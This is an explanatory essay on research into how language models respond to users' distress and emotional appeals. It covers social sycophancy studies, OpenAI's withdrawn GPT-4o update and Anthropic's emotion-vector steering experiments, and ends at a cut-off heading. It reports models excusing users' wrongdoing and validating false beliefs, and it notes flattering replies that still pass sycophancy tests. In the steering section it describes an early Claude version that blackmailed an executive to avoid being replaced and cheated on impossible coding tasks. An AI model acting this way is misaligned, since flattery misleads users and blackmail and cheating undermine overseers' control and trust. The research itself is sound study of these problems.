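Questions about a user's behaviour are closer to moral judgment than trivia questions are, and they rarely have an agreed answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image, and not just agreeing with a factual claim. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model has contradicted the user but still told them what they probably hoped to hear.

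Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on the forum Am I the Asshole? in which the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In a news report from Stanford University (2026), Cheng said by default "AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong".

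The models also responded to 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A typical model explicitly took a side on about 1,400 of them. Among the replies that took a side, the average endorsement rate was 47%, so a typical model openly approved of roughly one in ten of all the statements.

The forum result has a different weakness. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed, so the human rate of siding with the writer had to be zero. Any model more lenient than the forum would look sycophantic, even if it judged strangers the same way. A model could also fail to blame the writer because it was giving advice rather than a verdict, as the models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study mostly did unless told to judge.

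Such replies can affect the people who read them. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

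Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them as better. In one of the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral. Whether a reply took the participant's side affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone had no significant effect on either.

These experiments show that models often side with users and that doing so has consequences. None of them varied the user's distress, so they don't show whether distress makes models more likely to side with the user.

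### What changes when the model knows the user is lonely

The most direct test comes from *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind EmotionPrompt. The researchers compared each model with itself to avoid the problem of lenient standards. Seven models first evaluated the narrator in each of 200 posts from Am I the Asshole?, as if the narrator were a stranger. They then received each post as an ordinary message from a user. GPT-4.1 classified every response by whether it implied that the narrator had acted wrongly.

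One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. When the juror was someone other than the user, a model described this as highly unethical. When the juror was the user, it replied only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it was also told that the user had been feeling sad, it replied that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction at the outcome.

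When the narrator was the user instead of a stranger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical verdicts, GPT-5 dropped 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3%. The other four models fell between Claude and Llama. Models rarely moved the other way, from approving of a stranger to criticising a user. But only the prompt about a stranger asked for an evaluation, so the models may have dropped some of the criticism because nobody had requested it.

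Li and colleagues tested the effect of emotion by adding a note to the system prompt about how the user had been feeling lately, much as a chatbot's memory feature might. This test is cleaner because the model was replying to the user both with and without the note. The share of critical verdicts that models withheld rose by 12.9 percentage points on average when the user was lonely and by 10.3 when they were distressed. It also rose by 7.8 points when the user was joyful.

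The result for joy suggests that much of the effect doesn't come from distress. Distress added only 2.5 points more than joy, and loneliness about 5 points more. Li and colleagues didn't test a version with an unemotional personal detail, such as a recent house move, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from emotion. Any personal detail might make a model treat the exchange as a friendly chat, where unprompted criticism would seem out of place.

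The models also differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld between 17 and 25 percentage points more of its criticism, depending on the emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B changed least. But when the user mentioned their distress earlier in the conversation, the share of critical verdicts Claude withheld rose by 16 points, from about 28% to 44%. Claude's reply to that disclosure was also part of the conversation, so it may have been continuing the comforting tone it had already set. GPT-4o changed little when the user described their own feelings.

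### Silence is more common than agreement

Li and colleagues' labels for the forum posts don't separate withholding criticism from approving, since a reply that merely avoids the question counts as not blaming the user. In their second experiment, which does separate the two, the models responded to 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, and GPT-4.1 labelled each response as agreeing, partly agreeing, disagreeing or taking no position.

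A user's negative emotions mostly pushed the models towards taking no position. If a model partly agreed with a stranger's opinion, a user's sadness or distress generally made the model less likely to agree fully. If it disagreed with the stranger, it often did not disagree with the user, but it almost never switched to agreement. When the user was distressed, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 58 points. GPT-4o had disagreed with about 38 of the posts, so the rise amounts to 22 posts.

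Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy and describe several forms of it. Some replies discussed only the least controversial part of a post. Others restated the opinion and called the issue complex, or turned to the user's feelings and never came back to the opinion. GPT-5 also asked questions that changed the subject.

A friend might reasonably give way to someone who is struggling, at least when little depends on the answer. Giving way matters more when the user is about to act on a mistaken belief, and even a vague reply can mislead a user who takes the lack of an objection as approval.

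### Distress or a request for reassurance?

Distressed users often ask for reassurance too, so a model may be responding to the request rather than the distress. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested distress and requests for reassurance separately on nine open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. They used material from ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), ELEPHANT covers four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of a situation, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side they are on.

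Huang and colleagues used posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and asked the models to say outright whether the user was in the wrong, which ruled out evasive replies. In a small check on part of the data, they tried alternative wordings, such as "I feel emotionally overwhelmed by this". The table shows how much each kind of sentence changed the share of answers that sided with the user or agreed with a statement. The first figure is for the original wording and the second is the average for two alternatives.

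| What the user added | Siding with a user the forum had blamed | Agreeing with a questionable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | +5 / +6 points | −1 / +1 points |
| A request for reassurance | +15 / +14 points | +22 / +20 points |

Asking for reassurance increased the models' tendency to excuse the user about three times as much as expressing distress did. Distress had no consistent effect on the other task, in which models had to agree or disagree with statements that rested on unsupported assumptions. In one statement, a user insists that a man who has ignored them for days is taking them for granted.

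This fits the factual experiments, in which sadness barely changed how often ordinary models accepted a wrong answer. Ordinary models seem to judge a distressed user's conduct more leniently without becoming much more willing to endorse the user's beliefs. The effect on verdicts is modest, at around 5 points, and may not be purely emotional. Another of the wordings, "This situation has been really painful", includes the information that the conflict hurt the user, which could bear on who was at fault.

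### The update that OpenAI withdrew

This kind of problem reached the public through an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried too hard to please users, not only by flattering them but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

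OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked useful, had together caused the problem. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Through memory, a chatbot might learn that a user has been lonely, the situation Li and colleagues later simulated.

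OpenAI's checks before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. The episode fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer replies that take their side, which would make user ratings a poor way to detect sycophancy.

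OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither statement includes error rates for distressed and calm users, so we can't tell from the episode whether the model gave way to distress in particular or agreed too readily with everyone.

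### What a good score can hide

A model can pass a sycophancy test and still flatter the user. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, gave each response both a sycophancy score and a pass or fail verdict. Nearly 19% of the responses (1,658) passed despite a high sycophancy score. In the Gemini 3 generation, more sycophantic responses tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.50, and this link had strengthened from one generation to the next.

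According to the audit, people seeking support for unrealistic plans or a distorted view of themselves are especially exposed. This is an inference from how the models answered requests for validation, since the audit didn't compare distressed users with calm ones.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that a model can give different results through a programming interface than through an app. Researchers usually test models through the interface, while most people use an app, where the company may add its own instructions about tone.

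Developers publish the results of their own safety tests for major releases in system cards. An overall sycophancy score there is a poor guide to how a model treats vulnerable users, because a model could score well on average and still give way to the few who are distressed. A more informative test would put the same conflict to the model several times through the app, with a distressed user, a happy one and one who mentions some unemotional personal detail. It would report separately how often the model criticised the user, avoided the question and approved of what they had done.

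## Why would a text model respond to distress at all?

There are three main explanations. Models may have learned from human writing which judgments usually follow emotional language, instruction tuning may reward answers that sound caring, or models may contain internal representations of emotions that influence their choices. All three could be true, since learning from text could create the representations and instruction tuning could change when they become active. But they make different predictions. If learning from human text is enough to produce the effect, base models should already favour a vividly described child. If instruction tuning matters, the preference should be stronger in the finished assistant. If internal representations matter, altering them should change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same.

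### Learning from human text

Models learn by predicting words, so they tend to reproduce the patterns that recur most in their training text (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*). Charity appeals, novels and forum arguments all link suffering with sympathy and help. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, add that tracking emotions makes text easier to predict, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

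Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The base version of LLaMA 3 70B gave 86 cents more to the named child than in response to statistics, although nobody had trained it to be a caring assistant. Saim and Jiang note that compassion, the positive emotion that improved models' ratings of an act the most, also encourages forgiveness and charitable interpretation in people.

But this explanation predicts very little by itself. Human writing also includes cost-benefit analyses, textbooks on the identifiable victim effect and advice to set feelings aside, so the explanation could fit a model that ignores Rokia as well as one that favours her. A real test would require training two base models on texts that differed only in how often vivid suffering led to generous decisions.

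### Does instruction tuning strengthen the response?

Raiyan argues that training on human preferences amplifies the identifiable victim effect, because the people who rate answers reward emotionally attuned ones. The main evidence is a comparison of two versions of LLaMA 3 70B. The spread in the table is the gap divided by d.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift, named child | $3.11 | $5.00 |
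| Average gift, statistics | $2.25 | $4.01 |
| Gap | $0.86 | $0.99 |
| Spread of the answers | $1.83 | $0.72 |
| d | 0.47 | 1.38 |

After instruction tuning, the effect size (d) nearly triples, but the gap between the average gifts grows by only 13 cents, to 99 cents. Most of the increase in d comes from the instruct model's answers varying less. With the base model's spread, a 99-cent gap would give a d of about 0.54. Instruction tuning mainly made the model more generous in both cases, adding $1.89 to the average gift for the named child and $1.76 to the average gift prompted by statistics.

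Even this is hard to interpret, because the $5 limit may have hidden a wider gap in the instruct model and inflated its d.

Even if the gap had clearly grown, one pair of models would be weak evidence that preference training was the cause. The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of learning to imitate good replies. Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions may also differ in their training data and in other ways.

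The smaller pair of models doesn't help answer the question, because LLaMA 3 8B Instruct always gave $5 and the base version gave few usable answers, which conflict. At temperature 0, the base version gave the named child more than the statistical victims ($3.75 versus $3.00, d = 0.34), but across all its answers it gave the named child less ($1.40, d = −0.70).

Raiyan also cites the difference between GPT-OSS-120B (d = 1.55) and GPT-OSS-20B (d = −0.19). But OpenAI trained both as assistants, so comparing them can't show what a model was like before that training. The larger model's preference also reversed when the temperature changed.

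The hypothesis is also hard to refute as Raiyan states it. Raiyan attributes the result to training that rewards empathy when an assistant favours the named child, but suggests that training encoded a utilitarian preference when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 does not. Both explanations could be right, since companies train their models differently, but then we can't predict whether a new model will favour the child just from knowing that it had preference training.

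### Better evidence that chatbot training can distort moral advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) give stronger evidence about training in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, although they studied different biases. They gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

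404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a user who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead. In dilemmas based on Am I the Asshole?, reversing the question this way shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

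To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, showed neither (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Maier blames training the model towards "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

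Centaur also had extra training, so extra training alone can't explain the biases. A base model might look unbiased just because its answers are close to random, but Centaur's answers are not random. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, which covers a separate study, reports that Centaur matched people's behaviour much better than ordinary assistants did, even on new tasks.

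This shows that chatbot training can make a model's moral advice depend on wording in a way the base model's did not. But the comparison covers one family of models, and neither bias involves emotion, so it doesn't show that the same training makes models respond more to suffering.

The warmth fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence about sad users. Some models made more factual errors with sad users after training on warmer replies, so training can create this sensitivity. But those models learned to imitate warm replies written by GPT-4o and were not trained on people's preferences between answers. Separating the effects of imitation and preference training would require testing saved versions of several models from before and after preference training, using the same appeals and no $5 limit.

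### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

The third explanation concerns what happens inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as "desperate" or "calm".

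Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time that newer ones have since replaced. They began with 171 words for emotions. For each one, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, skipping the opening of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet. The vector for an emotion e is

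v(e) = average activation in stories about e − average activation across all the emotions.

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, such as their narrative form. The researchers also removed patterns that accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how far the model's activations pointed along each vector at any word.

To test whether a vector affects behaviour, they used activation steering, which adds the vector to the model's activations or subtracts it while the model runs. They measured steering strength relative to the typical size of the activations, so a strength of 0.05 means a change 5% as large as a typical activation. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in the answer must come from the steering.

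### When the vectors become active

The vectors were most active in passages that expressed or described the matching emotion, but they did not depend on emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

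This makes it harder to use the vectors to detect affective framing. If the "afraid" vector rose during an appeal about a starving child, a researcher would still have to check whether the vivid wording or the starvation itself caused the rise.

Tone could also affect how a model processes later facts. In another test, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described a big anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector was less active in the "really hard" version, even during the party description, and the difference was especially large just before the reply. An emotional opening to an appeal might likewise affect how a model processes the figures that follow, although the researchers did not test this.

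Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, reports that the "loving" vector became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply to a user who wrote that everything was "just terrible right now". The same vector was active just before the model answered each of 12 messages that implied different emotions, including one about a dog's death and one about a daughter's first steps.

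Just before the model replies, the emotion vectors seem to represent the tone of the coming answer more than the user's feelings. The researchers tested this with eight messages in which a suitable reply would have a different tone from the user's, such as one from a user who cheerfully dismisses weeks of chest pain. Emotion activity just before the reply was only weakly correlated with activity at the end of the user's message (0.11), but strongly correlated with activity in the reply itself (0.87).

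The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current words. The researchers also looked for a persistent emotional state but found no convincing evidence of one. The model may still recover emotional information from earlier in a conversation when needed.

### What steering changed

The researchers first measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between every pair of 64 activities, from being "trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, as chess players are rated. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

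They then steered the model while it read half of the activities and used the other half as controls. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, those most strongly correlated with preference also tended to change it most when added, so the vectors influenced the model's preferences as well as correlating with them.

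The researchers added the vector to the words describing an activity, so the model may have chosen differently because the activity seemed more pleasant, not because its own "mood" had changed. An emotional description affects an appeal in a similar way. But the researchers used a large push, at a strength of 0.5, and ordinary wording may never produce one that large.

Steering also affected sycophancy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude agree more readily with users' implausible claims, while subtracting them reduced agreement but made the replies harsher. When one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally expressed polite doubt and suggested ways to test the belief. With the "loving" vector added at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes. With the vector subtracted, it rejected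 the belief more bluntly. This is the study's closest link to the earlier results on distressed users, because a representation that is active in replies to sad people can also make a model validate false beliefs.

The effects extended to misconduct. In a test scenario, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It normally did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions did not always make the model behave worse.

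Steering results need careful interpretation because a steering vector can change more than its label suggests. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) added a direction associated with moral content to 14 models. This lowered their evaluations of both moral and purely descriptive statements, so the direction seems to have mostly added a negative tone. An emotion vector might similarly change a moral verdict by making everything sound better or worse.

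Sofroniew and colleagues did not ask Claude to divide aid or choose between victims, so their study doesn't show that emotion vectors cause the identifiable victim effect. They call the patterns "functional emotions" because the patterns influence behaviour, but say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable in *How Emotions Affect LLMs* whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

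### Did the vectors come from human text or from assistant training?

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the emotion vectors in the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base and finished models showed similar emotion activity just before a reply, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. The researchers conclude that the model largely inherited these representations from its training on human text.

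Further training changed how active the emotion vectors were. "Brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" increased, while "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" decreased. In one test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active both before and after the further training. But "weary" and "gloomy" were more active afterward, and the model told the user more directly that their isolation was a warning sign.

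In this case, assistant training did not create the caring response, and it made the reply franker. That counts against the idea that instruction tuning always makes models softer with people in distress, though other companies may train for other qualities. The comparison also depends on each vector representing the same thing in both versions of the model.

Similar directions exist in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed the measured emotion in the expected direction in all nine models it tested. Five were base models, including GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that adding a "pain" direction consistently affected the text that 25 models produced, but warns that any added direction makes related words more likely. A model that writes about pain when steered won't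 necessarily make different decisions about other people's pain.

### The distress ratings came after the donation

Raiyan tried to link emotion to giving by using the models' ratings of their own feelings. In Experiment 8, which compared one sick child with eight, each model rated on a seven-point scale how worried, upset, sad, disturbed and troubled it felt, and then how much sympathy and compassion it felt. Raiyan used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

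The calculation has two parts. The first, a, is how much identifying the victims raises the distress ratings. The second, b, is how much donations rise with each extra point of distress when identification stays the same. Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that seems to pass through distress:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b).

Raiyan found a total effect of 0.41. The path through distress accounted for 0.111 of this (27%), and the path through empathy for 0.024 (6%). Raiyan concludes that distress drives models' giving more than empathy does, as Kogut and Ritov reported for people.

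But the required answer format put the donation before the ratings, so the donation could have influenced the distress ratings but not the other way around. A model that had just given $5 might report more distress than one that had given $2, to be consistent. The same equation would then make it look as if distress had caused the donation, when the donation had in fact raised the distress rating.

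An internal state might still have affected both the ratings and the donations. Or the model might have learned that people who read about dying children both give money and say they are upset, in which case neither would depend on the other. The mediation analysis can't distinguish these possibilities. Its narrow confidence intervals show only that the ratings and donations were reliably related.

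Raiyan's own results are also hard to explain if distress is the main cause. Distress mediated the effect of identifying victims more strongly for a single child than for a group, yet identifying them raised donations more for the group. Something other than reported distress must have contributed to the group's larger increase.

Asking for the ratings first would not solve the problem, because the question could change the donation, as it changed punishments in Wu and colleagues' game. A model's report may also differ from its internal state. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector during impossible programming tasks, Claude cheated more often, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its writing. To find out whether such a state affects giving, researchers need to measure and change it directly.

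### The experiment that would connect the parts

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* identified internal features associated with generosity in the dictator game and showed that altering them changed models' choices. A steering vector from that game also worked in other games, including some where the other player could respond. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that adding an "altruism" vector made a model give more money as well as sound more generous, though very strong steering made some of its choices contradict its stated reasoning. Both studies altered generosity itself, so they don't show whether emotion leads to generosity.

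Other studies varied emotion but had no identified victim. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compared models' giving in sad and neutral conditions, with $5 to $15 to share. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models that did not reason before answering, which is the opposite of what we would expect if emotion worked in models as dual-process theory says it does in people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that an "emotional" steering vector shifts choices in moral dilemmas, but none of those dilemmas involved dividing aid between a named person and a group.

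A direct test would compare two appeals that match in danger, treatment and cost, one about a named child and the other about unnamed children. Researchers would measure several emotion vectors just before the model wrote its donation, because *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) finds that different kinds of empathy in supportive replies have separate, partly overlapping directions. If the appeal about the named child activated the "distressed" or "compassionate" vector more strongly, the researchers would subtract that difference and see whether the gap in donations shrank. They would also add it to the appeal about unnamed children and see whether the donation rose.

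Steering the model equally strongly in unrelated directions would show whether any disturbance had the same effect. Steering it along a direction for negative tone would test for the problem found with moral content. The researchers would also have to check whether steering changed the gap or only made the model more generous to everyone, as instruction tuning seems to have done to LLaMA 3 70B.

This design could also produce a more meaningful version of Raiyan's 27%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did something similar with Gemma 3 27B, which declined to answer 28% of questions when allowed to. Steering the model towards higher or lower confidence changed how often it declined, and shifts in its confidence in the available options accounted for 71% of the effect after controlling for question difficulty.

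Raiyan proposes that future work measure emotion representations during identified-victim appeals. No published study appears to have done this, or to have steered those representations during such a task. Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers could run the experiment on an open model such as LLaMA 3 70B, but only Anthropic could run it on Claude.

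## When is it a mistake to be moved?

Being moved is a mistake when the emotional material gives no reason to change the answer. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a reason, especially whether an identified person has a stronger claim to being helped than a statistical one. But none of the main positions supports choosing between two equally sick people based on who writes better.

Suppose a charity can pay for one heart operation and asks a model to choose between two applicants, Elena and David. They have the same illness, and their doctors give each an 80% chance of surviving five years with the operation and a 20% chance without it. David writes that he needs the operation and can't afford it. Elena writes a page about lying awake listening to her heartbeat, and about her fear that her three-year-old daughter won't remember her voice. The model recommends Elena.

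### The case for ignoring the letter

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. He held that it makes no difference whether the person is a neighbour's child or a stranger abroad whose name we will never know. Death is bad because of what the person loses, and David loses as much as Elena even if no one can picture his life. On this view, the charity should give them equal chances, for instance by drawing lots.

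The argument is even stronger for an institution. Writing a moving letter takes education, fluency in the charity's language and a willingness to tell strangers about private fears. A charity that is swayed by such letters in effect gives operations to the better writers, and it would struggle to defend that as a written policy.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a broader case in *Against Empathy* (2016). He defines empathy as feeling what you think another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy is also insensitive to numbers, because nobody can feel the suffering of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the suffering of one. Bloom recommends compassion instead, which he defines as caring about people without sharing their feelings.

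One of his examples, a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, resembles the charity's choice. People heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for help. Those told to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her ahead of children with a better claim to go first.

Defenders of empathy reply that people who feel nothing may not help at all. The first Rokia study gives them some support, since teaching donors about identified victims only made them less generous. But this defence is weaker for a model, because a model asked to rank a charity's applicants will do so whether or not anything moves it. Empathy could still help a model notice what an application form leaves out, such as pain that nobody thought to ask about.

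Equal treatment also allows some partiality. Most people think a mother may spend her savings on her own son before a stranger's, and a model advising her can take that into account. But the charity's model has no such relationship with Elena to justify favoring her.

### Does an identified person have a stronger claim?

Identified and statistical victims differ in more than vividness. Small and Loewenstein list four differences that Jenni and Loewenstein had tested in 1997 as causes of the identifiable victim effect:

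- An identified victim is more vivid.
- An identified victim will certainly suffer without help, while statistical victims face only a probability of harm.
- People judge an identified victim's case after the misfortune has happened, when responsibility is easier to assign.
- The risk to an identified victim is concentrated on one person instead of being spread over a large population.

Jenni and Loewenstein found strong evidence only for concentration, the share of a group that is at risk. A disease that kills 100 people seems much more disturbing if they were a whole group than if they were spread across a country. An identified victim is the extreme case, a group of one in which everyone is at risk.

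That explains what people do but doesn't show that they are right to do it. Some philosophers think concentrated risk does matter morally, and their best argument comes from contractualism. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. On his view, we compare people's objections one at a time and don't add up many small objections to outweigh a large one.

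Suppose a hospital can either save Anna, who will otherwise certainly die, or remove a one-in-1,000 risk of death from each of 5,000 other people. Anna can object that she will die without treatment, while each of the others can object only to a one-in-1,000 risk of death. If we judge these objections by each person's prospects at the time of the choice, Anna's is far stronger, so the hospital should save her. Johann Frick defends this way of judging risks in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015).

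The obvious reply is that the small risks add up. Across 5,000 people, a one-in-1,000 risk means five deaths on average. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the hospital can be more than 99% sure that saving Anna will leave at least one other person to die. Sophia Reibetanz argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that when we know a principle will harm someone, that person's objection should have the full weight of the harm, even if we don't know who they are. On that view, somebody among the 5,000 has an objection as strong as Anna's.

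The result also depends on whether we ask before or after people know who is in Anna's position. Beforehand, all 5,001 people would have preferred a policy of prevention, because it gives each of them about a one-in-5,000 chance of dying, while a policy of saving the identified patient gives them about one in 1,000. A contractualist can answer that Anna now faces certain death, and that it is little comfort to her that she would once have agreed to prevention. But this answer implies that a person's claim can become stronger just because we learn a new fact.

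In the Pittsburgh housing appeal, each family on the list had only a chance of a house until the charity chose one family, which then stood to gain a house for certain. If what matters is how strong the strongest individual claim is, donors had more reason to give after the charity's choice than before it. That is odd, because their money would house one family either way.

I find no way for this argument to rescue the preference for a named child, even if it succeeds.

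Risk is concentrated when each person is in great danger, and naming a victim changes only what the reader knows. The millions of hungry children in the famine statistics were also particular children, and many may have been in as much danger as Rokia. The contractualist argument applies to choices such as whether to rescue a trapped miner or make mines safer. It doesn't support favoring Elena, because she and David face the same risk.

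### Feelings as evidence

A better defence of being moved is that feelings carry information. Doctors can't measure pain directly, so they depend largely on what patients tell them. If Elena writes that she can't sleep, her heart condition may be worse than it appears from the form, and a model that ignored everything emotional would miss that evidence.

How much a letter should count depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a charity has no medical records and thinks it equally likely that an applicant's illness is severe or mild. If 60% of severely ill applicants write movingly and 40% of mildly ill ones do, then

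odds of severe illness after a moving letter = 1 × (0.60 / 0.40) = 1.5.

That raises the probability from 50% to 60%, so the charity would be right to give the letter some weight. But Elena's and David's records already give their prognosis. Among people with the same prognosis, the sicker ones may be no more likely to write a moving letter, in which case the ratio is 1 and the letter should change nothing.

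Emotion might also correct a failure of understanding. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions involve judgments about what matters, so they can be accurate or mistaken. A reader who learns that David has a 20% chance of surviving and feels nothing may not have grasped what that means for him. On this view, the model could be right about Elena and wrong about David. Treating them differently is still a mistake, but the remedy is to take David's situation as seriously as Elena's, without caring less about her.

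In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that we blame people largely for the ill will or indifference their actions show. Remorse suggests that someone now rejects the attitude they acted on, which is a reason to blame them less and perhaps to trust them more. But someone who regrets breaking a promise has still broken it. Saim and Jiang asked models how acceptable an act was, so a higher rating for a remorseful person may mean that the model confused judging the act with judging the person. A motive, unlike remorse, can affect how acceptable the act itself is.

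### Should a model match people, follow rules or decline?

Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer, who created the Contextual MoralChoice dilemmas, discuss three policies for models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. A model could refuse to answer moral dilemmas, give the same answer however someone frames the case, or respond to context as people do.

Refusing avoids imposing a biased judgment on anyone, but Sauter and Schirmer consider it inadequate, because users can get round refusals with creative prompts and because models increasingly help people make decisions that involve moral questions. If the model declines in the charity's case, somebody still has to choose, and a tired employee may be moved in the same way by the same two letters. Refusing makes more sense if the model also lays out the facts and states that they favour neither applicant.

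Fixed rules suit institutions that must treat identical cases identically. But a model that applies them can be so consistent that it ignores a real difference, such as whether an action is routine or urgently necessary. Sauter and Schirmer call this "contextual blindness". A model can reduce this risk by asking questions when a case is unclear. It could also apply the user's own policy, which is realistic for a charity with written criteria, though Sauter and Schirmer doubt that ordinary users could specify a complete moral framework.

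A model that matched human sensitivity could respond to details that no rule anticipated. But people's sensitivities differ, so a developer would have to decide whose to copy. Sauter and Schirmer also warn that human judgment is not an ideal target. People in their survey favoured those close to them, and the participants were mostly from Western, educated populations, so copying their judgments could build their biases into the model. In the charity's case, a model that matched people perfectly might choose Elena for the same bad reason people would.

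Sauter and Schirmer also describe models' current sensitivity as "pattern-based mimicry", a reaction to striking words without real moral understanding. Their evidence is limited. They note that large models react strongly to some cues but barely shift on dilemmas where people shift a lot, but their survey was too small to show reliably which dilemmas those are. A model could also respond to the right reasons without shifting exactly as people do.

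The best policy may depend on the model's job. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need low sensitivity to context, while a personal assistant might need more. The charity's model should probably apply fixed criteria to the choice, but use judgment to work out whether a letter contains a relevant fact. It would then take account of Elena's symptoms without rewarding her prose.

### What developers say they want

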